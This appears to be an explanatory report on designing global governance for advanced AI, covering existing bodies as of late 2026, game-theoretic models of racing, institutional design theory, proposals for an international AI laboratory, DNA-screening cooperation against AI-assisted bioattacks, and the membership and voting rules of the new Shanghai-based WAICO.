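# Designing and resourcing global governance of advanced AI

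## What a global AI regime is and what exists in December 2026

A global AI regime is a set of rules, institutions and practices through which states jointly govern artificial intelligence (AI). No single regime exists. In December 2026 governments work through voluntary principles, company reporting schemes, expert networks, international meetings, one treaty that still lacks the ratifications to take effect, and one new organisation in Shanghai. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with none in charge of the others. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, forecast this outcome for AI. It compared AI with climate policy, where a framework treaty, a scientific panel, several funds, the World Bank and a coalition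 of cities each handle part of the problem.

Advanced AI, which developers usually call frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and their likely successors. The legal term "AI system" is much broader. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, defines it as any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers a bank's credit-scoring tool as well as a frontier model. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international body, who prepare its meetings, collect its members' reports and continue its work between sessions.

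### Why national rules may not be enough

Most AI regulation is domestic and will probably stay so. The EU backs its AI Act with fines, and China imposes binding rules on algorithms and generated content. But "AI knows no borders", as the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* puts it. People almost anywhere can download or rent a model that a company trained in another country, and the government of the country where the model causes harm may have no authority over the developer.

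Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-backed World Internet Conference, argue that individual countries struggle to constrain AI and that none can escape its effects. Their argument about jurisdiction is stronger than their statistics, which support it only in part. They cite 11,079 cyberattacks that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, but only 322 of these, about 3%, hit more than one member state, and the count includes attacks that did not use AI. They also report that documented AI incidents rose from roughly 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, though closer press attention may explain some of the rise.

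Fear of a rival is another obstacle to national rules. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to restrain and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries play once and cannot check on each other, a promise made beforehand does not help, because it does not change the payoffs and neither side can see whether the other is keeping its word.

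Checking helps if breaches are penalized. A penalty of more than 2 for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does if inspectors catch every breach, but the penalty has to exceed 4 if they catch only half. Repetition can also help. Suppose the countries choose again every year, each sees what the other did, and a single breach ends cooperation for good. A country that breaches then gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint is the better choice if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But a government that expects a decisive lead within a year or two has little reason to care about later years, so its choice is close to the one-shot version.

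The game may also mislead, because it leaves out danger to the racer. Say that a race by either country exposes both to a disaster, such as losing control of a powerful system, and that this risk is worth a loss of 3 to each. Racing alone now pays 2, mutual racing pays −2, and a country that restrains while the other races gets −3. Mutual restraint still pays 3. A country that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. A country that expects its rival to race will still race, since it faces the disaster either way and −2 is better than −3. With these numbers, restraint is the better bet once each side thinks the other more likely than not to restrain. That is a problem of trust, and inspection or shared evidence about the risk could solve it without any penalty. (If the danger fell only on the country that raced, restraint would pay regardless.)

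Much therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger, and they disagree. There are also more than two players, and some are companies. The Carnegie Endowment lists competition between major powers and between leading companies among the strong incentives against global regulation. A state can also race on some capabilities and hold back on others, which a table with two rows cannot show.

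Most countries neither build advanced AI nor decide how others build it, and their own laws mainly govern its use. The United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN, warns that many states risk becoming "mere bystanders" while the technology transforms their economies, and points out that the UN gives every one of them a seat. This concern is more about fairness than safety, since the United States and China could agree to end their race without giving other countries any more say. A regime needs broad membership to give those countries a say, but stopping a race takes only a few powerful parties and a way to check on them.

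### What exists

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an inventory of more than a hundred bodies and compare fifteen prominent ones. They find that bodies which admit only like-minded states concentrate on rights and safety, while bodies open to all give more weight to development and sovereignty. They also score each body on its formal structure, from a charter to voting rules. The score is a poor guide to power, since the Council of Europe's AI convention gets four points out of five although it is not yet in force.

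The OECD principles are the oldest of the main instruments. The OECD's council adopted them in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed a set drawn from them the next month. There are five principles (on inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability) and five recommendations for national policy. None is legally binding, though the OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow them. By May 2023, governments had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions, but it is hard to tell how many would have happened anyway. The clearest sign of the OECD's influence is the Council of Europe's treaty, which copies its definition of an AI system almost word for word.

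The G7 group of rich democracies began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. A wider group of voluntary supporters, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), had 66 member countries and regions in March 2026. Companies can report each year on how they apply the code. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler reporting form, and more than 50 organisations pledged to fill it in, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and a Korean preparatory school. Anthropic was not on that first list, but says it already reports on its safety policy through the framework. Companies write the reports about themselves, and the reports are hard to compare. Ministers promised this year to hold talks on making different risk assessment frameworks more comparable, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers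 agree on priorities on AI*.

Only one of these instruments is a treaty on how states must handle AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must manage risks, give people a way to complain and set up independent national oversight. Each state reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can interpret the text and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation.

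The exclusions matter at least as much for advanced AI. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, and therefore much of what a frontier laboratory does before release. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity to limit the convention's effect, but how far companies are exempt depends on the party. The EU has since declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, which adds little for companies in the EU because the Act already binds them. Norway also chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine took the looser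 option.

In late October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. Even if the other four came in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification takes parliamentary time and legal review, and it would set in motion a conference that could gradually turn vague duties into firm expectations. A government gets credit for signing and has to do little in return, though the general law of treaties bars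 a signatory from defeating the treaty's purpose before it ratifies.

The remaining bodies are newer or less formal. Ten members run a network of AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced systems. The network met in Seoul this year, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026). A series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July and received a preliminary report from the UN Panel, a group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed this year. Ten days later, 29 states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

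| Body | Began | Members | Can it bind? | Can it inspect? | Can it pay for work in member countries? | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | 2019 | 38 OECD members, plus partners | No | No | No | In use; last revised May 2024 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | G7; 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group | No | No | Only through members' own projects | New reporting form since May |
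| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Yes, once in force | No | No | Not in force |
| Network of AI security institutes | 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | No | No | No | Active; new name since December 2025 |
| AI summits | 2023 | No fixed list; 28 countries at the first | No | No | No | Most recent in India, February |
| UN Panel | 2026 | 40 experts | No | No | No | Preliminary report in July |
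| Global Dialogue | 2026 | All 193 UN members | No | No | No | First meeting in July |
| WAICO | 2026 | 38 founding states | On dues and procedure; no rules for AI developers yet | No known power | Yes, in principle | Ratifications under way |

WAICO's legal status is unsettled. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two dates. Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a Russian newspaper column on the agreement's text, says the organisation may collect dues and donations and run joint projects. No G7 or EU country has joined. None of the eight has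 a known right to enter a laboratory or a data centre.

### The case against a global regime

A new body would join many existing ones. A small foreign ministry cannot staff a hundred forums, and companies may end up answering similar questions for several of them. The Carnegie Endowment lists gaps and redundancy among the costs of a regime complex, along with forum shopping, where a government unhappy with one institution turns to another or founds its own. Supporters of global rules see the same crowding as a reason for more coordination. The United Nations Foundation fears a world of incompatible rules and safety tests, and wants the UN to help fit them together. The effect of a new institution would depend largely on whether it absorbed any of the old ones. Institutions can merge, as the OECD and the previously separate Global Partnership on AI did in 2024. They now have 46 member countries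 between them. But some duplication may be worth keeping, since rival forums can try different approaches.

International bureaucracy is also slow. Even the OECD, which is quick for such a body, did not revise its definition of AI to account for generative AI until November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The Council of Europe convention has one ratification after two years, and every party would have to accept any amendment. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, an essay in The Loop, doubts that a UN effort would produce a binding treaty, citing the UN's trouble getting its treaty banning nuclear weapons ratified. Voluntary schemes move faster, and the G7 took only months to go from launch to a code of conduct. But they are faster because they bind nobody, so they cannot restrain a rival who is tempted to race.

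Authoritarian states might plausibly bend a global regime to their own ends. China's rules on generative AI target content that might encourage "subversion of state power", and a world body that counted such content as a safety risk would lend censorship international approval. One vote per state would give a dictatorship the same weight as a democracy. Inspections could also reveal the workings of a company's systems to rival governments. Excluding authoritarian states has drawbacks too, because a deal on the AI race without China would leave out one of the main competitors. The Carnegie Endowment thought Britain was right to invite China to the first summit. A mandate limited to dangers that every government fears would give authoritarian states less opportunity to misuse the regime. The Council of Europe's convention already lets its members restrict a state that they have expelled over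 serious human-rights violations.

The last objection is about national control. Voters cannot remove an international secretariat as they can their own government, and a legislature that has promised to follow global rules can no longer simply change its mind. Large powers feel this most. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network of institutes. A country with no AI developers has less control to lose and may gain some. Treaties usually protect sovereignty by letting parties leave, and any party can leave the Council of Europe's convention on little more than three months' notice. This reassures parliaments, but it would be a serious weakness in a treaty meant to stop a race, because a country that had secretly prepared to race could give notice and be free of its promise within four months.

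## Deciding which jobs need an international body

An institution's rules have to suit its job, so a designer should settle the job first. A treaty against racing, for example, needs a longer notice period for withdrawal than an agreement about reporting forms does. Public debate has often started with the institution instead. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Within months, according to the Carnegie Endowment, others had proposed bodies modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

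A more careful procedure is to name the problem, identify the kind of cooperation it needs, choose the function that would supply that cooperation, and only then choose an institution. Naming the problem means saying who might harm whom, by what route, whether national governments can prevent it on their own and, if not, why not. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn against wasting effort on an international agreement where a single company can put the safeguard in place, or on pressing companies one by one where the safeguard depends on every country.

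Even a problem that crosses borders may not need a new body. Maas and Villalobos (2023) describe three alternatives in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*. A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate at home and rely on foreign companies to adopt its rules, states can apply existing international law, or they can give an existing organisation a new mandate. Governments now tend to expand the role of existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and Maas and Villalobos think people who propose bodies modelled on those from decades ago often underestimate this.

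### The kind of cooperation

Protection from dangerous AI, like a stable climate, is what economists call a global public good. Every country benefits from it, and it is hard to exclude any of them. Economists expect countries to supply too little of such goods because each can enjoy what the others pay for. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett showed that some global public goods are much easier to supply than others, depending on whose effort decides the result. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduced Barrett's scheme and applied parts of it to AI.

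| Kind of good | The result depends on | Example outside AI | Example in AI | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best attempt by any country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | A method for proving that a system will stay within set limits | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease | Basic safety checks wherever developers work | Usually |
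| Total effort | Everyone's contributions added up | Slowing climate change | A worldwide record of AI accidents | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries holding back | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to build systems that nobody can control | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | A common format for safety reports | No, once enough countries take part |

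Suppose three countries put in 9, 4 and 1 units of effort. A single-best-effort good reaches level 9, a total-effort good reaches 14, and a weakest-link good reaches only 1. A donor then has three more units to give. If the good depends on the best effort, the units should go to the leading country, which raises the level to 12. If it depends on the weakest link, they should go to the country with 1, which raises the level to 4, because giving them to the leader would achieve nothing. If it depends on total effort, the choice of country makes no difference. A regime that mistakes one kind of good for another can therefore spend its whole budget without raising the level.

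Addressing one danger often requires several of these goods. AI Impacts split the problem of safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) into two parts. It treated the technical work of controlling such a system as a single best effort, which some country would probably attempt for its own sake if there were no race. The other part, stopping governments from seizing the benefits for themselves, requires mutual restraint, which each government is strongly tempted to break. AI Impacts assumed that governments would run AI development, but companies lead it today, so an agreement would also require governments to be willing to restrain their own companies.

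Some jobs arguably fit more than one category. Blomquist and colleagues classify jointly writing safety standards as a case of total effort, but adopting an existing standard looks more like coordination. The difference matters because coordination is comparatively easy. Maas and Villalobos cite von Ingersleben's finding that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

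### How the problem should shape the institution

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) offer a way to work out an institution's design from the problem it addresses. They argue that states build institutions deliberately to serve their own goals, so differences between institutions are not random. They look at five features: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues the institution covers), centralisation (whether one body handles important tasks such as gathering information or settling disputes), control (how members make decisions) and flexibility (how the rules adapt to surprises).

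These features should suit the obstacles that make cooperation hard. States may be tempted to cheat or may disagree about who gets the gains. They may be numerous and very unequal in power. They may be unsure what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works. Koremenos and colleagues offer 16 conjectures, each about how one obstacle affects one feature. A strong temptation to cheat favours a smaller membership, a wider range of linked issues and more centralisation. Disagreement over gains favours a larger membership, because more members make more trades possible. Uncertainty about others' behaviour favours gathering information centrally, and uncertainty about the future favours rules that members can revise.

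States in an agreement against racing would be strongly tempted to cheat and would struggle to see what their rivals were doing. The theory points to a few members and a central monitor. Sharing AI with poorer countries is largely a dispute about who pays and who gains, which points to a broad membership. A single body doing both jobs would therefore face conflicting demands on the size of its membership. Koremenos and colleagues recognise this conflict and suggest keeping the membership small and settling the dispute over who pays and who gains by adding other issues to the negotiation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how an added issue can help secure agreement, since it offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

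The theory is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power, and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, calls such explanations of the spread of informal organisations "weak and incomplete". Koremenos and colleagues concede that many designs fail because states misread their situation. They also assume that states value future gains enough to cooperate, and set aside crises in which immediate incentives outweigh long-term ones. A government that expects a decisive lead in AI may be in such a crisis, and no choice of membership or voting rule will help unless that expectation changes.

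### The functions and their models

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list eight functions that might need international action and group them into four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips.
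- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would carry out technical safety research on a large scale.

In their table, only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs are marked with an unqualified "yes" for managing rivalry between states. These two functions also require the most from governments.

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. They separate coordinating rules from enforcing them, and two of their models, political norm-setting and emergency response, have no direct counterpart among the four institutions above.

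| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Matching functions in Ho and colleagues | Best-known precedent | Main way the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Climate panel (IPCC) | Almost two decades of joint climate assessments came first, and AI companies hold much of the data |
| Political consensus and norms | Set norms, in part | UN climate conferences | Governments do not yet agree on what the main AI problem is |
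| Policy coordination | Set standards; support their use | Civil aviation organisation (ICAO) | A leading model can be out of date within a year, before a standard is ready |
| Enforcement | Monitor compliance; control inputs | IAEA | Uranium is a physical material that inspectors can count, but a trained model is a file that people can copy |
| Emergency response | None | Financial Stability Board | Central banks can lend to a failing bank, but nobody can recall a copied model |
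| Joint research | Conduct safety research; develop frontier AI | CERN | Private companies already own the best systems |
| Sharing benefits | Distribute AI and enable access | Gavi, the vaccine fund | A vaccine is hard to misuse, but a general-purpose model can help an attacker |

A function may still be workable when the analogy with an older institution fails, but designers can't copy the part of the institution that doesn't fit. For instance, many enforcement proposals concentrate on data centres because chips are physical and countable, even though models are not. Access to AI can also serve as an incentive, as well as spread benefits. Maas and Villalobos describe an argument by Stafford and Trager that a clear leader can share technology with countries that have little hope of catching up, in return for their staying out of the race. This bargain suits most states but offers much less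 to a close rival, which has a real chance of winning.

Since 2023, institutions have taken on several of these jobs. The UN Panel works on scientific consensus, the Global Dialogue and the G7 on norms, and the AI security institutes on testing, while WAICO may pay for access. None of them monitors whether states comply with limits on AI development, and none has emergency response as its main job. An emergency service would be easier to set up than a monitoring body. Maas and Villalobos point to a 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which AI proposals have mostly overlooked as a model. Under a similar agreement for AI, states would be asked to report a dangerous failure quickly, without first having to accept inspectors.

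### A CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share equipment that none of them could afford alone. Member states pay for it directly, and each has one vote on its council. An essay by Elliot Jones for Chatham House, a London think tank, describes growing interest in an AI version, but people use "CERN for AI" to mean at least three different projects.

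The most modest option is a safety laboratory like Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and companies would give its researchers controlled access to their models. It would study how to make systems reliable and hard to misuse, and publish tests, auditing tools and data for detecting bias. This work would help regulators who lack good tests, academics who can't afford the computing power, and countries with no AI developers. Chatham House argues that an intergovernmental laboratory would be better protected from political pressure than any national one because it would have legal immunities.

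A shared builder would develop advanced AI itself, and under the following plans it would serve its members first. LAION, an open-source AI group, called for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, run by the United States and its allies. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers" should build together, citing Airbus and CERN. Members would gain more control over the AI that their industries use and more weight in setting global rules. Other plans give the United States the lead. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an allied partnership that would start with a pilot, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The research group Forethought proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, which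 built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day and its partners would have limited influence, which should make the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable to Washington.

The most ambitious version is a monopoly. Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium, which Maas and Villalobos review, would run the only advanced AI facility in the world. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most mental tasks.) No one else could exceed a set limit on computing power, and the consortium would share its discoveries only after showing that they were safe. The idea goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal, never adopted, to give an international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The AI monopoly would in principle serve everyone, but everyone would have to trust whoever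 ran it.

All three would face practical problems. CERN's largest machine took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers to build, although a data centre is quicker to expand because its parts are modular. A safety laboratory would depend on companies for access to the best models, and companies fear theft. It might also draw safety researchers away from the developers building the most dangerous systems. Critics of large government projects add that safety research has no single agreed goal, unlike the wartime atomic bomb project.

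A CERN for AI could also speed up the race its supporters hope to slow, because the shared laboratory would be another competitor unless its members closed their own projects. Suppose three projects are racing and each independently has a 20% chance of skipping a vital safeguard. The chance that at least one skips it is 49%. A fourth project with the same odds raises this to 59%, while merging the original three into one lowers it to 20%, if the merged project is no more likely to skip the safeguard than each original was.

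Rivals may also react to an allied laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that a project led by the US government would aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and recommends that its leaders be prepared to slow down if they can't proceed safely. China might think an allied laboratory had the same aim. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, a project designed to win the race would be a mistake even for its members.

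Supporters have two replies. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with strong AI could make falling behind less frightening, and so reduce the pressure to race. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that a project should focus on speeding up helpful capabilities, since not all frontier AI is equally risky. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tried, and a coalition strong enough to reassure its members could also alarm everyone else. A monopoly would end the race only if every capable state obeyed the limit, which would require the same trust and inspection as a treaty against racing. Forethought also warns that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if AI progress became explosive. It therefore wants a coalition of democracies to run such a project under explicitly temporary arrangements,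 with large benefits and guarantees of sovereignty for the countries left out.

The safety laboratory withstands the race objection best, though not completely. Blomquist and colleagues point out that research that makes models easier to understand can also make them more capable. Work on monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms is easier to separate from capability, so a laboratory could start with these and restrict access to riskier results. The argument for a shared builder is much weaker unless its members agree to limit what they do outside it.

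### One agency or several

A designer who has chosen several functions still has to decide whether to assign them all to one body. The Carnegie Endowment favours a regime complex for AI because separate bodies can work on several problems at once, choose different members for different tasks, and begin before anyone has ratified a treaty.

A central agency would cost less to administer than several separate bodies or direct dealings between states. If all 193 UN members deal with one body, there are 193 relationships to maintain. Seven separate bodies with full membership would need 1,351, and direct dealings between every pair of states would need 18,528. Each extra body also needs its own administration. In practice, most separate bodies would have fewer members, which would reduce the difference.

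Whether a small forum or a central agency is faster depends on the stage. A few willing states can set up a small forum quickly, whereas a central agency has to satisfy everyone before it opens and may then wait a long time for real powers. The IAEA began in 1957 but did not get its strongest inspection rules until 1997. But once a central agency is working, it can be faster in an emergency because every government knows whom to call.

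Separate bodies also allow more experimentation, and a bad standard in one of them does less damage. Koremenos and colleagues describe the risk that, when a central agency links many issues, failure on one could undo agreement on the rest. Maas and Villalobos report Howard's argument that central control over frontier AI would entrench today's leading laboratories and make societies less free.

The main argument for centralisation is that separate bodies can leave gaps between their duties. One might test whether a model can help build weapons while another collects the company's description of its safeguards, with neither responsible for checking the safeguards against the test results. Separate bodies also make forum shopping easier. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, the countries that produced most patents moved discussion of intellectual property from its own UN agency to the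 World Trade Organization to get stronger enforcement. Forum shopping therefore doesn't always weaken rules, but it tends to favour states with the power to move the discussion. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a warning of how far governance can fragment when major powers disagree.

A sensible division would give jobs that depend on each other to the same body. For example, if access to AI is the reward for following safety rules, the body that grants access must know who follows them. Scientific assessment should be more separate, because experts whose findings trigger penalties will come under pressure to change them. A small coordinating office, such as the one Kemp and colleagues proposed for international AI law, could look for gaps without commanding the other bodies. This arrangement costs more than a single agency, but it can start with existing bodies.

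### An example: AI-assisted biological attacks

Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that criminals or terrorists could turn AI's growing skill in biology into a weapon, and models have become far more capable since. Suppose a small group asks an AI system for help in making a dangerous virus, orders DNA from a commercial supplier and releases the result. The model, the supplier and the first victims may be in three different countries, and none of the three governments controls the whole chain. (Weapons programmes run by states are a separate problem, which the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids.)

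Biosecurity involves several kinds of cooperation. Screening DNA orders is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker will look for the most careless supplier. If each of 193 countries independently had a 99% chance of screening properly, the chance that all of them did would be only 14%. Vaccines and better detection are closer to a single-best-effort problem, so one rich country could pay for them and share the results. A common list of dangerous sequences is a coordination problem, although its managers would have to keep parts of it secret.

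The kind of cooperation needed to safeguard AI models changes over time. While only a few companies can build a sufficiently capable model, safeguards depend on mutual restraint among them. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. Restraint by the leading companies would then protect much less, and safety would depend more on whoever had the weakest safeguards.

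The next step is to choose functions. For model safeguards, the countries with leading developers need shared tests and a promise to act on the results. The AI security institutes could run the tests without a new organisation. DNA screening needs far wider participation, along with a common standard, money and training for poorer countries, and some check on whether governments enforce the standard. States have fairly little reason to cheat, since an epidemic could reach their own people, but they can't easily see what suppliers elsewhere are doing. The logic of Koremenos and colleagues therefore favours a central source of information more than heavy penalties.

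A small international unit that judges whether each country supervises its DNA suppliers properly would be more practical than inspecting every laboratory. Biology laboratories are numerous and have many legitimate uses, and negotiators have never agreed on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. Trager and colleagues have proposed this approach for AI more generally, with trade barriers against countries that fail. The convention's existing support unit could house the work if states gave it the mandate and the staff. It could begin with the practices of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that Maas and Villalobos mention among the more successful cases of voluntary governance. An international body would fill the gap left by such a voluntary group, which can't bind suppliers who stay outside it.

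Test purchases would show whether the system was working. If investigators placed 100 disguised orders in a country and suppliers stopped all of them, the true failure rate would probably be below 3%, as long as the orders resembled those of a real attacker. If the number of certified countries rose but test orders still got through, the system would clearly be failing. Even a good screening system would do nothing about dangerous models that people had already downloaded, so governments would still need to pay for vaccines and early detection.

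## Deciding who joins and how votes are counted

Screening DNA orders requires nearly every country to take part, whereas an agreement not to race to build advanced AI could start with the few states able to do so. Whatever its purpose, a founding treaty has to settle who may join, who judges whether they qualify, and how members decide when they disagree.

### Three entry rules

The simplest rule is to let every state join, as the UN and WAICO do. This gives countries that only use AI some say over how others build it, and nobody has to judge which governments deserve to belong. But agreed texts tend to be vague, because governments that disagree on most issues must all accept them. An open body is probably failing if states can join without changing anything they do.

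Other bodies admit states that share certain values. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports cooperation with other states that share the same values, and the treaty's rules for joining reinforce this condition. Once the treaty is in force, a state outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate it can join only by invitation, with every party's consent. Members with similar political systems find it easier to accept strong duties and to trust each other with sensitive information. However, a values test works poorly for an agreement against racing, because it can exclude the main rivals. A government can also abandon the shared values after it joins, and other members may be reluctant to say so.

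Membership or voting rights can also depend on capability. Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty, but a state that joined after the founders gets a vote only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, and about half of the 58 parties have one. An AI body might require a country to have companies that train frontier models, or enough chips to do so. This would bring together the states whose restraint matters most, in a group small enough to negotiate details. Countries outside the group would suspect a cartel, with some reason, since members could write the rules to protect their own lead. The requirement would also go out of date. If computing costs keep falling at the estimated rates that Ho and colleagues cite, many more states could reach today's frontier within four years, and the promise of a seat would give them another reason to try.

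A treaty can combine these rules. The IAEA has members with very different political systems, but it reserves some of the 35 seats on its board for the states most advanced in atomic technology, and the full membership elects the rest. An AI regime could guarantee council seats to the states with leading developers and let the others elect representatives. It could also write its values into members' duties and admit any state that accepts inspections. For most safety work, accepting inspections is a better test for membership than a state's political system, because inspectors can check conduct more easily than values. A body that shared dangerous technology would have reason to be more selective.

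### WAICO as a test of open membership

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, a report from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. No country publicly committed itself until 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. China counted 38 founding members by November.

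*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 participating countries: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's people. UN population figures for mid-2025 put the share at about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the group's population.

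Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to work on civilian AI. Any state may apply to join, without conditions, but the Council, on which every member sits, has to approve each application. The existing members could so turn an applicant away even though the agreement gives no grounds for refusal. The Council elects a chair, taking geographical balance into account, and a secretariat in Shanghai carries out its decisions. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice, compared with little more than three months under the Council of Europe's convention.

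WAICO's money comes mainly from annual dues, which are set on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes. It may also earn revenue from projects and take donations from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each donation, and none may distort the organisation's purposes.

At least two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. Members first seek consensus, and if that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, so 18 votes can be enough, which is slightly less than half of the membership. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but two-thirds of a 20-member quorum is 13.3, so it takes 14.) China has one vote like every other member, and Magliveras mentions no veto. In theory, the 18 least populous of the 37 listed members could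 outvote it, although they have only 5% of the group's people. They might not want to, since China is the host and the only member with developers near the frontier.

Early decisions could rest with far fewer governments, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that in a three-member WAICO one vote could settle a question, though that is true only if the other member present abstains. The broader worry is sound, since the first members could adopt financial regulations and rules of procedure that later members would inherit. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the Russian news service Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted it later that month. One more approval would bring it into force.

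A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to place WAICO among fifteen instruments and institutions. They used public documents to record how each one admits members, how wide its membership is, and how strongly it emphasises different principles, scoring each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2 and WAICO +2. On their chart, only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

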